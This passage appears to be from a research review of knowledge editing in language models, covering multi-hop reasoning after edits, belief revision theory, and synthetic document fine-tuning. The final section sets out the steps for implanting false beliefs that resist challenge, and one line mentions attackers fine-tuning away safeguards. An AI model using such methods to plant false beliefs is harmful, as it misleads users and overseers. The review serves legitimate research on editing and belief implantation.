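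The order of the layers doesn't explain everything. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about whom fictional people had married and where those spouses were born. Each fact came in 30 wordings. The models learned the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

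If the wrong order were the only problem, facts stored at random depths would be in the right order about half the time, and the models should have scored roughly 50%. The researchers then forced the order by training layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second. Accuracy stayed close to chance when the model had to answer immediately.

The models succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same training document or the same prompt, or when they had learned one of the two in pre-training. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Most edits are of this kind. When an edit makes Sunak prime minister, the model already knows about his marriage. Combining two edited facts is likely to be much harder.

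Larger models may have less of this problem. Balesni and colleagues compared unedited frontier models on questions about real people and things, and the gap in accuracy between answering immediately and reasoning in text first seemed to narrow with size. But these models may have memorised some of the answers from their training text.

### Three failures of ROME

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how these limits affect ROME. The researchers inserted the same facts at different layers of GPT-J and asked two-step questions from MQuAKE, with prompts that encouraged the model to answer immediately. The table gives the results as percentages. Its last column, from a separate test on CounterFact, shows how often the model still rated the true answer as more likely than the inserted one for similar subjects.

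| Layers edited | Edited fact comes first (spouse question) | Edited fact comes last (Glasgow question) | Similar subjects preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

The first failure, which Biran and colleagues had described, is that recall happens too late. When the edited fact is the first step, editing at layer 5 works far better than editing at layer 20. When it is the last step, editing at a later layer works somewhat better, because the model has had time to identify the bridge.

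Editing a later layer, however, causes a second failure, in which the fact becomes tied to the wording of the edit. When He and colleagues reworded the direct question, the model recalled facts used as first steps 92.5% of the time after edits at layer 5, but only 31.7% after edits at layer 20. The third failure is that the model overuses the edited answer, giving it even when the question requires a different one.

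Their remedy, redundant editing, puts a copy of the fact in several layers so that at least one is in the right place. With six layers, average accuracy on the two kinds of question rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. The paper describes this as a gain of at least 15.5 percentage points, but 15.5 is the gain for the best combination tested.

All of that gain comes from questions where the edited fact is the last step, so the right answer is the inserted word itself. A model that overuses this word will get many of them right by accident, and this model clearly did overuse it, preferring the inserted answer to the true one for 83% of similar subjects. On questions that require reasoning onward from the new fact, like the spouse question, six copies did worse than one. The result is therefore weak evidence that redundant editing helps a model draw consequences.

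*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) shows how much this distinction affects MQuAKE scores. For one model, 241 of 300 two-step test cases ended in the inserted answer. Direct weight edits and fine-tuning also fail on opposite kinds of question. The next table compares ROME on GPT-J with two methods that Shi tested on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. All the models answered immediately.

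| Method | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes last |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, layer 5 | 28% | 4% |
| AlphaEdit | 46–53% | 2–12% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 81–89% |

ROME and AlphaEdit tie the new fact to its subject, so they work poorly when a question refers to the United Kingdom only as the country where a university is located. Fine-tuning teaches the model to say "Rishi Sunak" in a much wider range of contexts, which helps when Sunak is the answer but not when the question is about his wife. An overall score for two-step questions depends on how many of each kind it includes, and a method can raise it without making the model better at reasoning from the new fact.

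### Training on the consequences

One response is to teach the model the consequences directly instead of relying on it to infer them. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) describes an early version of this idea. It aims for a model whose beliefs are compatible with one another and complete, meaning that if the model gives a high probability to $P$, and $P$ implies $Q$, it also gives a high probability to $Q$.

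The method starts from a document stating the new information, and the model itself writes further statements that the document implies or contradicts. For example, it infers from the false claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom that the UK is famous for country music. Training then draws on these statements. For the Sunak edit, they might include the name of the prime minister's wife.

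The approach covers only the consequences that a person or model thinks to write down. Shi's results suggest that this is a real limit. CaKE, a 2025 editor, fine-tunes a model on practice questions that another model writes about each edit. On questions like the spouse question, it scored 27% to 34%, about the same as plain fine-tuning, and it improved only on questions whose answers had appeared in its training text. Another method, in which the edited model wrote its own multi-step questions, scored 34% to 38%.

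Logical rules can extend an edit to related facts more systematically, as in *ChainEdit* (2025). Huang and colleagues found that adding ChainEdit to AlphaEdit raised logical generalization only from 60.5% to 62.7% on Llama 3 8B.

### Planning the edit and its neighbours together

Huang and colleagues first measured how badly existing methods control ripple effects. On average, five editors applied to GPT-J updated 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed, but also changed 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. Their own method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization, starts by listing both kinds of fact for each edit. It then chooses new values for all the facts that should change, before touching any weights, by minimising

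$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) + \alpha \sum_i (1+d_i)\lVert v_i - Wk_i\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2$$

Here $k_i$ is the key of fact $i$, $v_i$ its planned value and $o_i^*$ the desired answer.

- The first term is small when the planned values produce the right answers.
- The second limits how far each value moves from its current position, $Wk_i$. The limit is stricter when $d_i$ is large, which means that the key closely resembles the key of a fact to be preserved.
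- The third pulls two values together when their keys are similar, as measured by $s_{ij}$, because a single matrix can't easily turn similar keys into very different values.

A final check rejects any edit whose planned values still don't produce the right answers. On Llama 3 8B, it rejected 3.7% of requests, and Huang and colleagues included those requests in their results.

The method scored 72.1% on logical generalization and 72.4% on relation specificity on this model, compared with 63.1% and 58.7% for the best rival on each. Its success rate on the edited fact itself was 96.2%, lower than AlphaEdit's 99.2%. The terms of the formula seem to work as intended. Removing the second lowered relation specificity to 56.1%, and removing the third lowered logical generalization to 61.2%.

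So a method can improve propagation without weakening containment, although more than a quarter of the relation-specificity answers were still wrong. But the method edits many of the consequences directly, so we can't conclude from its scores that the model has inferred them. The comparison between methods is fair, because the other editors received the same lists of related facts.

### Editing the circuit for a question

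Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, choose where to edit by looking for the parts of the model used in multi-step answers. They compare the model's activations on a pair of prompts, such as one asking for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country and another asking the same about Lionel Messi, and estimate from this how much each connection between components contributes to the answer. They keep the few thousand most important connections, called a circuit, and fine-tune only the components in it.

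The model answered multi-step questions using components in the middle and later layers that it didn't use for single-step questions about the same facts. A method based only on how the model recalls "the prime minister is Sunak" would miss these components.

With circuit-based editing, GPT-2 Large answered 50.4% of MQuAKE's multi-step questions correctly, compared with 35.0% with CaKE. The gap was smaller on the larger GPT-J, at 59.3% compared with 56.3%. On GPT-2 Large, circuit-based editing led to lower direct recall of the edited facts than CaKE did, 64.9% compared with 71.7%.

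The scores combine questions in which the edited fact comes first with those in which it comes last, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from reasoning onward from the edited fact. Zhao and colleagues also find each circuit using a prompt that contains the chain of facts, but a developer often won't know in advance which chains will matter. Their containment results look excellent, with changes of 0.1% on MMLU and 0.24% on a test of common sense, but such broad tests are a poor measure of damage to similar facts.

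### Writing facts in the form the model reads

According to Shi, fine-tuning fails because it teaches the model to output a new name without changing the activations it uses at the bridge. In the spouse question, the later layers need the phrase "the prime minister of the United Kingdom" to produce activations like those for Rishi Sunak. Qwen2.5 7B finishes using the bridge at about layer 24 of 28. The activations there were closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before an edit, and in only 38% after fine-tuning.

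An intervention supports this account. Shi took edited models that answered 21% to 28% of these questions correctly and replaced only the activations at the bridge with those the original model produces when it reads the new entity's name. Accuracy rose to about 55%, so the models could evidently perform the second step once they had the right input.

Shi's editing method, LEGIBLE, makes this correction part of the training. For a subject $s$ and its new answer $o$, it minimises

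$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\left(\frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and $w$ sets the weight of the additional terms. $h_t(d(s))$ is the activation vector at layer $t$ for a description such as "the prime minister of the United Kingdom". The target $e_t(o)$ comes from the original model as it reads "This is about Rishi Sunak". The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ holds the activations for other subjects of the same relation in place, such as "the prime minister of Canada".

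The table shows results for questions in which the edited fact comes first, all answered at once. "Neighbours kept" is the share of correct answers about the same relation for other subjects that were still correct after the edit.

| Model | Unedited, original facts | Fine-tuning | LEGIBLE | Neighbours kept: fine-tuning | Neighbours kept: LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30% | 71% | 42% | 66% |
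| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 30% | 62% | 26% | 46% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52% | 30% | 63% | 33% | 62% |

The edited models combined the new facts with old ones more often than the unedited models combined facts they had learned in pre-training. They also did better under a stricter score that counted any answer mentioning the bridge or the old answer as wrong, and on Qwen2.5 14B, where LEGIBLE reached 78%. LEGIBLE also worked on questions from Balesni and colleagues that link fictional people to real things. With it, Llama 3 8B answered 49% of these correctly, compared with 17% after fine-tuning and 67% when the question named the real thing.

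Of the 2026 remedies, this one has the best evidence that a model can reason onward from an edited fact without writing anything down. But containment is still poor, as the edits lost between a third and just over half of the correct answers about neighbouring subjects. AlphaEdit kept 93% to 99% of those answers and answered 46% to 53% of the questions that begin with the edited fact, so a developer who cares most about containment might prefer it.

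### How much written reasoning recovers

In MQuAKE's results for GPT-J, written reasoning reduced the drop in accuracy caused by editing by at most about half. For invented facts, ROME edits lowered accuracy by 33.1 percentage points when the model answered at once and by 19.6 when it reasoned first. For real changes, the drop with MEND shrank from 18.3 points to 8.6. With ROME, it hardly changed, because reasoning helped the unedited model just as much. Fine-tuned models gained almost nothing from reasoning. Balesni and colleagues got much better results from written reasoning, but their training included many wordings of each fact and worked examples of how to combine such facts.

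The remaining problem seems to be mostly one of recall. Zhong and colleagues also built MeLLo, which keeps the edits in an external memory. It has the model split a question into steps, answer each one, look up the most similar edit and correct the answer if the two conflict. With one case in memory at a time, GPT-J answered 85.9% of the questions about real changes correctly, compared with 11.3% after ROME edits. The model could therefore reason from the new fact when it was given the fact. After a weight edit, it has to recall the fact itself, partway through its reasoning and in words that may differ from those of the edit.

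Edits kept in an external memory are harder to use when there are many of them. When MeLLo held the edits for 3,000 invented cases, its accuracy fell from 38.9% to 14.2% with GPT-J and from 52.1% to 30.9% with GPT-3.5, partly because it had to find the right edits among thousands.

Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, improve on this approach by training the model to reason with the edits it receives. They fine-tune it on worked examples, then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format. When a user asks a question, software retrieves the most relevant edit and adds it to the prompt.

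Three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters scored about 92% on the MQuAKE measure that Fu and colleagues use to assess multi-step inference, compared with 72% to 77% for AlphaEdit. Part of the training data came from MQuAKE, so the models had practised on similar questions. Although no edit changed the weights, the models kept only 73% to 86% of their answers to unrelated zsRE questions, while simpler methods that only add the edit to the prompt kept 100%. The new fact also stays outside the model, so the stored belief doesn't change.

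*EtCon* (2025) describes another way that training a model to reason after a weight edit can fail. The training rewarded the model for giving the edited answer but not for being consistent. The model reasoned through the problem, inserted the edited answer, and then immediately corrected itself, so it had apparently learned to write that answer without accepting it.

Reversed relations may be the hardest case, even for a model that reasons well. To work out which country Rishi Sunak leads, the model would have to consider the United Kingdom before it could retrieve the edited fact.

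## Which other beliefs should change after an edit?

Even with a tool that could set every belief in a model exactly, someone would have to decide what to set them to. The benchmarks described so far mostly use cases where the answer is obvious. For example, if Rishi Sunak becomes prime minister, the prime minister's wife is Akshata Murty. Many edits have less obvious consequences, and deciding which other beliefs should change is the problem of belief revision. Philosophers and computer scientists have found rules that exclude bad answers, but none that always identifies the right one.

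### What logic leaves open

Suppose a model holds three beliefs:

- A viper is a vertebrate ($p$).
- If a viper is a vertebrate, it has a brain ($p \rightarrow q$).
- A viper has a brain ($q$).

A developer now wants the model to stop believing $q$. Removing $q$ alone isn't enough, because $p$ and the rule together still imply it. The model also has to give up either $p$ or the rule. If it gives up $p$, it no longer has a view on whether vipers are vertebrates. If it gives up the rule, it allows for a vertebrate without a brain. Both results are consistent, so logic provides no reason to prefer one.

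Which other beliefs should change can depend on why someone holds them, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) shows. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both men learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Before the news, they would have given the same answers about the party and about Smith. So a model's answers before an edit may not be enough to determine what it should answer afterward.

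### Minimal change

The most influential approach is the AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) still calls it the field's gold standard. The theory represents beliefs as a set of sentences, $K$, that includes everything its members logically imply. No person or model works out all of these implications, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted $K$ as what someone is committed to believing. Practical systems often use a belief base instead, which is a list that leaves out beliefs that are merely derived from others. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) notes that this makes the computation more manageable.

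AGM has three operations. Expansion, $K + p$, adds a belief and removes nothing. Contraction, $K \div p$, removes a belief along with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest. Revision, $K * p$, adds a belief and keeps the whole set consistent. It combines the other two:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

To accept that vipers are vertebrates, a model first gives up the belief that they aren't and any beliefs that imply it. It then adds the new belief and its consequences.

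The guiding idea is minimal change, which means giving up beliefs only when necessary, and then as few as possible. In the viper example, the largest groups of the three original sentences that don't imply $q$ are $\{p\}$ and $\{p \rightarrow q\}$. Each loses as little as possible, so minimal change alone doesn't determine which group to keep either.

Gärdenfors proposed giving up the least entrenched beliefs first. A belief is more entrenched the more useful it is for explaining things and making decisions. Laws of nature usually rank above single facts because they explain more. The rule that vertebrates have brains explains far more than the viper's classification does, so the model should probably keep the rule and reconsider the classification.

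*Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* restates the theorem that a revision method satisfies all eight AGM postulates exactly when it follows some ranking of possible worlds, choosing the highest-ranked worlds in which the new belief is true. The postulates don't determine which ranking to use, so somebody has to supply it. Two people with different rankings can satisfy every postulate and still disagree about vipers.

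The postulates also do little to protect unrelated beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they allow an agent that learns something contradicting its beliefs to discard everything except the new claim and its consequences. A model that believed vipers were invertebrates could forget all of geography on learning that they are vertebrates, and still satisfy the postulates. Logicians have proposed further postulates to protect irrelevant beliefs, but these require a definition of relevance.

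Undoing a change raises a similar problem. Under AGM's Recovery postulate, removing a belief and then adding it back must restore all the original beliefs. Suppose you read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discover that the book is a novel and stop believing that she had any children. A reliable source later tells you that she had a child. Under Recovery, you would again believe in both the son and the daughter, though the only evidence for them was the novel.

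Which other beliefs should change also depends on whether an edit corrects an error, which logicians call revision, or reports a change in the world, which they call updating. If a developer edits Ali Kanaan's team because he has changed teams, the model should still believe that he used to play for Sporting Al Riyadi Beirut. If the old answer was a mistake, the model should also stop believing that he ever played there. An edit written as a subject, a relation and a new object doesn't show which of these the developer means.

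### Degrees of belief

In AGM, an agent either believes something or doesn't. Bayesian theories use probabilities instead. When an agent learns $s$, its new probability for any other claim $x$ is

$$P'(x) = \frac{P(s \text{ and } x)}{P(s)}$$

The usual argument for this standard is that agents who follow it can systematically outperform others in prediction games, such as betting on future events.

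Suppose that 95% of French people speak French and 5% of other people do. For someone whose nationality is uncertain,

$$P(\text{speaks French}) = 0.95\,P(\text{French}) + 0.05\,\bigl(1 - P(\text{French})\bigr)$$

If the model assigns probability 0.1 to the person being French, it should assign $0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14$ to their speaking French. If an edit raises the first probability to 0.9, the second should rise to $0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86$. It reaches 0.95 only if the model becomes certain that the person is French.

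Raising the probability that the person is French from 0.1 to 0.4 should nearly triple the probability that they speak French, from 0.14 to 0.41. A test that counts only changed answers would miss this increase, because "no" is still the more likely answer.

The calculation assumes that the edit does not change the 95% and 5% figures and that the model has no separate evidence about the person's languages. Such evidence also makes "A viper is venomous" a reasonable neutral neighbour. A model's training data contains plenty about viper venom, so reclassifying the animal should hardly affect that belief. Hase and colleagues (2024) instead consider a newly discovered species. Learning that it is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much.

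Bayes' rule is also a poor guide if we treat edits as certain. Learning $s$ raises its probability to 1, and no later evidence can then lower it. A developer who expects to correct the model again needs to give each edited statement a probability below 1.

### Twelve open problems

Hase and colleagues argue that model editing inherits these difficulties and adds some of its own. They describe twelve open problems in three groups.

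| Group | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the task | Background beliefs | The same new fact can support different conclusions in models with different prior beliefs. |
| | Many possible worlds | If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, which country would they be from? |
| | Complete corrigibility | A fully editable model would accept that the moon is made of cheese, but nobody knows what else it should then believe. |
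| | Missing context | "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source or evidence. |
| | Coherence at all cost | A model with other work to do can't spend unlimited computation on making its beliefs consistent. |
| Building benchmarks | Labelling entailment | How likely is a new species of vertebrate to be venomous? |
| | Vague claims | People can argue endlessly about whether half of Americans live "paycheck to paycheck". |
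| | Correcting real errors | As models improve, they make mistakes mainly on questions that are hard for people to label. |
| Assuming editable beliefs | Agent or simulator | A model may express the beliefs of different speakers in different contexts. |
| | Agent or database | A model may store what people put into it without any aim of being consistent. |
| | No learned way to revise | A few training steps on one sentence may have little to do with weighing evidence. |
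| | Editing confidence | A model can express 80% confidence through its output probabilities or in words. |

The problem of background beliefs comes from a puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple counts as evidence that all ravens are black. How much evidence it provides depends on how many objects remain unseen. If every raven so far has been black and only one object is left, finding that it is a green apple proves the claim, but if billions are left, the apple provides almost no evidence. Two people who disagree about the number of objects can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple.

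A strange answer after an edit may come from bad reasoning, or it may follow sensibly from a strange belief the model already had. To tell which, a researcher would have to check the relevant background beliefs first. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing research that had done so.

Even when everyone agrees on the background, an edit can leave several possibilities open. The philosopher David Lewis suggested choosing the possible world most similar to our own. That works for some claims, but if an edit makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots, a world in which both are American doesn't seem clearly closer to ours than one in which both are Canadian. Edits that only deny something often have this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, a model would have little reason to prefer any particular new address.

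Developers would like to test their tools on a model's most central beliefs, since these should be the hardest to change, but the consequences of changing them are also the hardest to work out. If a model is edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese, for example, it is unclear whether it should also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Hase and colleagues suggest that some edits, such as $2 + 2 = 5$, may be so absurd that no method should have to handle them.

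It is also unclear when a model should accept an edit at all. AGM requires accepting all new information, but some later theories don't. Makinson's "screened revision", for example, protects a set of core beliefs and rejects any input that conflicts with them. A public chatbot should probably accept its developer's corrections but resist a user who insists on something false, or an attacker who fine-tunes it to remove its safeguards. Editing datasets don't record where a claim comes from, so researchers can't use them to test whether a model treats these sources differently.

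The main difficulty in building benchmarks is labelling entailment. Experts may reasonably disagree about whether a new vertebrate is venomous, and people are often bad at assigning probabilities to uncertain claims. Averaging their answers doesn't necessarily help. If half the experts say 10% and the other half say 90%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes.

The last group of problems makes failures hard to diagnose. When an edit doesn't carry over to a related question, the editing method may be at fault, the model may be bad at keeping its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating a different speaker whose beliefs the edit didn't change. Further training toward truthful answers probably gives chatbots a more unified set of beliefs, but nobody knows how unified.

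There is little reason to expect ordinary training to teach a model how to revise its beliefs, because predicting a fixed body of text doesn't require the model to absorb a new fact and work out what else must change. But Hase and colleagues cite research in which models sometimes learned more during fine-tuning from sources that had proved reliable. An editing method might be able to use that ability.

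### A test against an ideal reasoner

To avoid many of these problems, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer. They took entities such as people and places from Wikidata and kept ten relations, grouped into five pairs in which an upstream property makes certain downstream properties more likely. For example, where someone studied affects their probable occupation, and place of birth affects citizenship.

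The researchers generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about 100,000 facts. They deliberately let up to four of each fact's ten basic sentences give a wrong answer. They also included sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and sentences that labelled other sentences true or false. They then trained an 83-million-parameter model from scratch on this text, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts.

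The ideal reasoner is a Bayesian model fitted to the same text. For an upstream property, it starts with one count for every possible answer and adds one for each supporting sentence. For a downstream property, it computes

$$P(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} P(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\,P(o_u \mid s, r_u)$$

Here $s$ is the person, $r_u$ and $r_d$ are the upstream and downstream relations, and $o_u$ and $o_d$ are possible answers. To find the probability that someone is an architect, the reasoner multiplies the probability that the person studied at each university by the share of its students who became architects, then adds up the results. This is the same calculation as in the French example, with more than two possibilities.

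The benchmark has 5,000 test cases. For each edit, the ideal reasoner received just enough new evidence to raise the probability of the edited claim to at least 95%. The researchers edited the language model by fine-tuning its MLP layers with a method very similar to ROME. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the ideal reasoner's, before and after editing. The last column covers only edits that should change the downstream answer.

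| Claim tested | All edits | Edits with a downstream change |
|---|---|---|
| The edited claim | 96% → 100% | 90% → 100% |
| Downstream claim, same subject | 93% → 76% | 97% → 1% |
| Same relation, another subject | 92% → 91% | 91% → 90% |
| Downstream relation, another subject | 92% → 92% | 98% → 98% |

The edits always worked on the target claim and hardly affected other subjects, but when the downstream answer should have changed, the model gave the right answer only 1% of the time. Nearly all of the 76% in the middle column must therefore come from cases where the old answer was still correct. In one example, the researchers changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. This changed the ideal reasoner's most likely occupation for her from Hollywood producer to politician, but it did not change the language model's.

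The model's probabilities were wrong too. For edits with a downstream change, the average gap between the model and the ideal reasoner on the downstream claim grew from 34 to 59 percentage points. Logically, the probability the model gives to a university as Coates's place of study should also equal the probability it gives to the full sentence being true. Across all edits, these two probabilities differed by an average of 40 points before editing and 52 after. Much of this incoherence existed before the edits, and the model doesn't seem to have learned what words like "and" and "not" mean. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

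The 1% figure also depends on which ideal reasoner we choose. This one infers Coates's occupation only from where Coates studied, even though the training text included sentences about people's occupations. A Bayesian who also gave weight to those sentences might reasonably still believe that Coates was a Hollywood producer. Someone who has often read that a friend is a doctor doesn't usually stop believing it after learning that the friend went to a different university. Hase and colleagues accept that there are many possible Bayesian models to imitate. The experiment clearly shows that the edit didn't spread along the statistical links in the data, but it's less clear whether it should have spread as far as this reasoner implies.

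### Are clear cases enough?

Most editing research goes ahead without settling any of this, and there is a good argument for that. Tests of two-step questions and inherited properties mostly measure failures on answers that nobody disputes. For example, a developer doesn't need a theory of belief revision to know that a model edited to believe Labradors are cats should stop saying that they bark. People also revise their own beliefs reasonably well without agreeing on a theory.

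Researchers can also test only whether related beliefs change in the right direction, without specifying an exact probability. The direction of a change is much easier to agree on than its size. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives the example of a model trained to believe that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025. The model should then become more confident that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026, while its unrelated beliefs stay the same. The paper reports that this test still revealed a difference between two models. The model with 3 billion parameters changed related beliefs in the expected direction but also disturbed unrelated ones, while the model with 8 billion had roughly the opposite problem.

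The inverse cube law of gravity is a harder test of this argument, because it is unclear what should happen to the length of the Earth's year. The formula that Slocum and colleagues implanted was $F = Gm_1m_2/r^3$. For a circular orbit of radius $r$ around a Sun of mass $M$, the period $T$ follows from

$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2 r^3}{GM} \;\;\text{(inverse square)}, \qquad T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2 r^4}{GM} \;\;\text{(inverse cube)}$$

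The second formula gives a number only if we know $G$, and the real value of $G$ is part of the real law. The answer therefore depends on what we decide to keep unchanged.

| Kept the same | Length of the year | What changes instead |
|---|---|---|
| The number for $G$ in metric units, and all masses | About 390,000 of our years | Objects on Earth weigh about 6 million times less. |
| The Sun's pull on the Earth, and all masses | 365 days | Objects on Earth weigh about 23,000 times more, and Jupiter orbits the Sun in 27 years instead of 12. |
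| The Sun's pull on the Earth, and the weight of objects on Earth | 365 days | The Earth has about 1/23,000 of its mass, and the Moon takes about seven months to orbit it. |

Circular orbits are also unstable under an inverse cube law. A slight disturbance sends a planet spiralling into the Sun or away from it, so strictly speaking there would be no lasting year.

Minimal change doesn't pick out one of these worlds, because each preserves something the others don't. Entrenchment doesn't help much either. It normally favors keeping laws over single facts, but here the edit replaces the law, and few facts are better established than the length of the year. The developer has to choose a world and describe it, as Slocum and colleagues did.

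Some cases are still clear. A model that believes the inverse cube law shouldn't also call it false. The model that Slocum and colleagues edited used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when they asked it to critique a text that stated it. We can count that as a failure without deciding anything about the year.

Clear cases are therefore good for exposing bad edits, and for an edit like the one about the viper, they may cover most of what a developer cares about. They are much less useful for confirming that an edit to a basic principle has succeeded. If the edited model answers that a year lasts 365 days, it may have inferred that the Sun's pull on the Earth must be unchanged, or it may never have applied the new law to the Earth's orbit.

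## Can training on synthetic documents implant a belief that holds?

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on thousands of machine-written documents describing a world in which a new claim, such as an inverse cube law, is true. When Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit, only SDF implanted beliefs that usually survived both indirect questions and direct challenges. It works well for false claims that are plausible to the model, but implanted beliefs that contradict basic knowledge remain fragile.

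### From one description to 40,000 documents

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) adapted the technique from earlier safety experiments and tested it as a general way to change beliefs. Slocum and colleagues built on their procedure, which works as follows.

1. The researchers write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true, and break it down into key facts.
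2. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then thinks up specific documents of each type.
3. The model writes the documents, which are about 500 tokens long on average.
4. It criticises and revises each one, mainly to make it clearer and more consistent with the description.
5. The researchers put the same short marker in front of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Both steps make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
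6. They fine-tune a chat model to predict the text of all these documents, much as in pre-training. The marker itself doesn't count toward the training loss.

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. Writing the documents cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with GPT-4.1 nano.

The universe context specifies many consequences that a one-line edit leaves open. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. One of the implanted facts reverses this result. A one-line edit might state only that Kansas voters approved the amendment. The universe context adds that it passed by 52% to 48%, that a ban on abortion after six weeks took effect immediately, and that several other states hurried to prepare amendments of their own.

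The model therefore doesn't have to infer which possible world the developer means, although no description covers everything. A detailed description also makes it harder to tell whether the model has inferred a consequence itself. An answer that Kansas now has a six-week ban, for example, may just repeat the documents.

### Testing 24 false facts

Slocum and colleagues call how closely an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training its "belief depth". They tested whether a model uses the fact in other tasks, whether it still affirms the fact under pressure, and whether its activations represent the fact as true (the subject of the next section). They implanted 24 facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time.

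| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days. |
| Earlier events | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022. |
| Subtle falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

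The first class is the least informative because the model's original training data didn't cover these events. The real events were also often so surprising that the model rated the false version as more likely even before training on the synthetic documents. One entry in the published list, an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, really happened.

For AlphaEdit, the researchers split each description into single sentences and edited each one into the model. For prompting, they used the system prompts described earlier. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response fitted the false version of the world or the true one. The scores exclude ambiguous responses.

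Three of the tests check whether the model uses a fact that the question doesn't state. For the false claim that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they look like this:

- **Downstream task:** write the code for a smart oven.
- **Causal implication:** recommend heat safety rules for a commercial bakery.
- **Fermi estimate:** work out roughly what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how fast hotter ovens wear out.

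The published results are mostly charts, and the table summarises what Slocum and colleagues conclude from them.

| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream tasks | Usually uses the claim, unless egregious | Poor | Usually uses the claim, unless egregious |
| Causal implications and Fermi estimates | Often uses the claim | Poor | Often uses the claim |
| Instruction to doubt its training | Belief falls sharply | Poor | Belief falls slightly |
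| Finding the error in a text that states the claim | Often rejects the claim | Poor | Usually misses the error, unless egregious |
| Four-turn debate | Often gives up the claim | Poor | Usually keeps the claim, unless egregious |

AlphaEdit often implanted one detail of a story without the rest. A short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment. A longer sentence adds words before the subject, which changes the key that the edit uses. Making many more edits per claim didn't reliably help. AlphaEdit is designed for single facts, so implanting a whole story was a hard test.

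Beliefs implanted by SDF also carried over to other languages. The documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

The scores for indirect reasoning probably overstate how much the models inferred. One false fact was that traders unconsciously prefer prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. In a published example, the researchers asked for the yearly tuition income of graduate programmes that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The SDF model estimated $66 million and cited several invented studies from its universe context as reasons for high demand. The prompted model also mentioned the Fibonacci effect but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which didn't mention the effect. A model can therefore include an implanted claim in its reasoning without the claim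 changing the answer much.

Other cases look more like real inference. For example, the model trained on the inverse cube law also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

### Why prompted beliefs collapse under challenge

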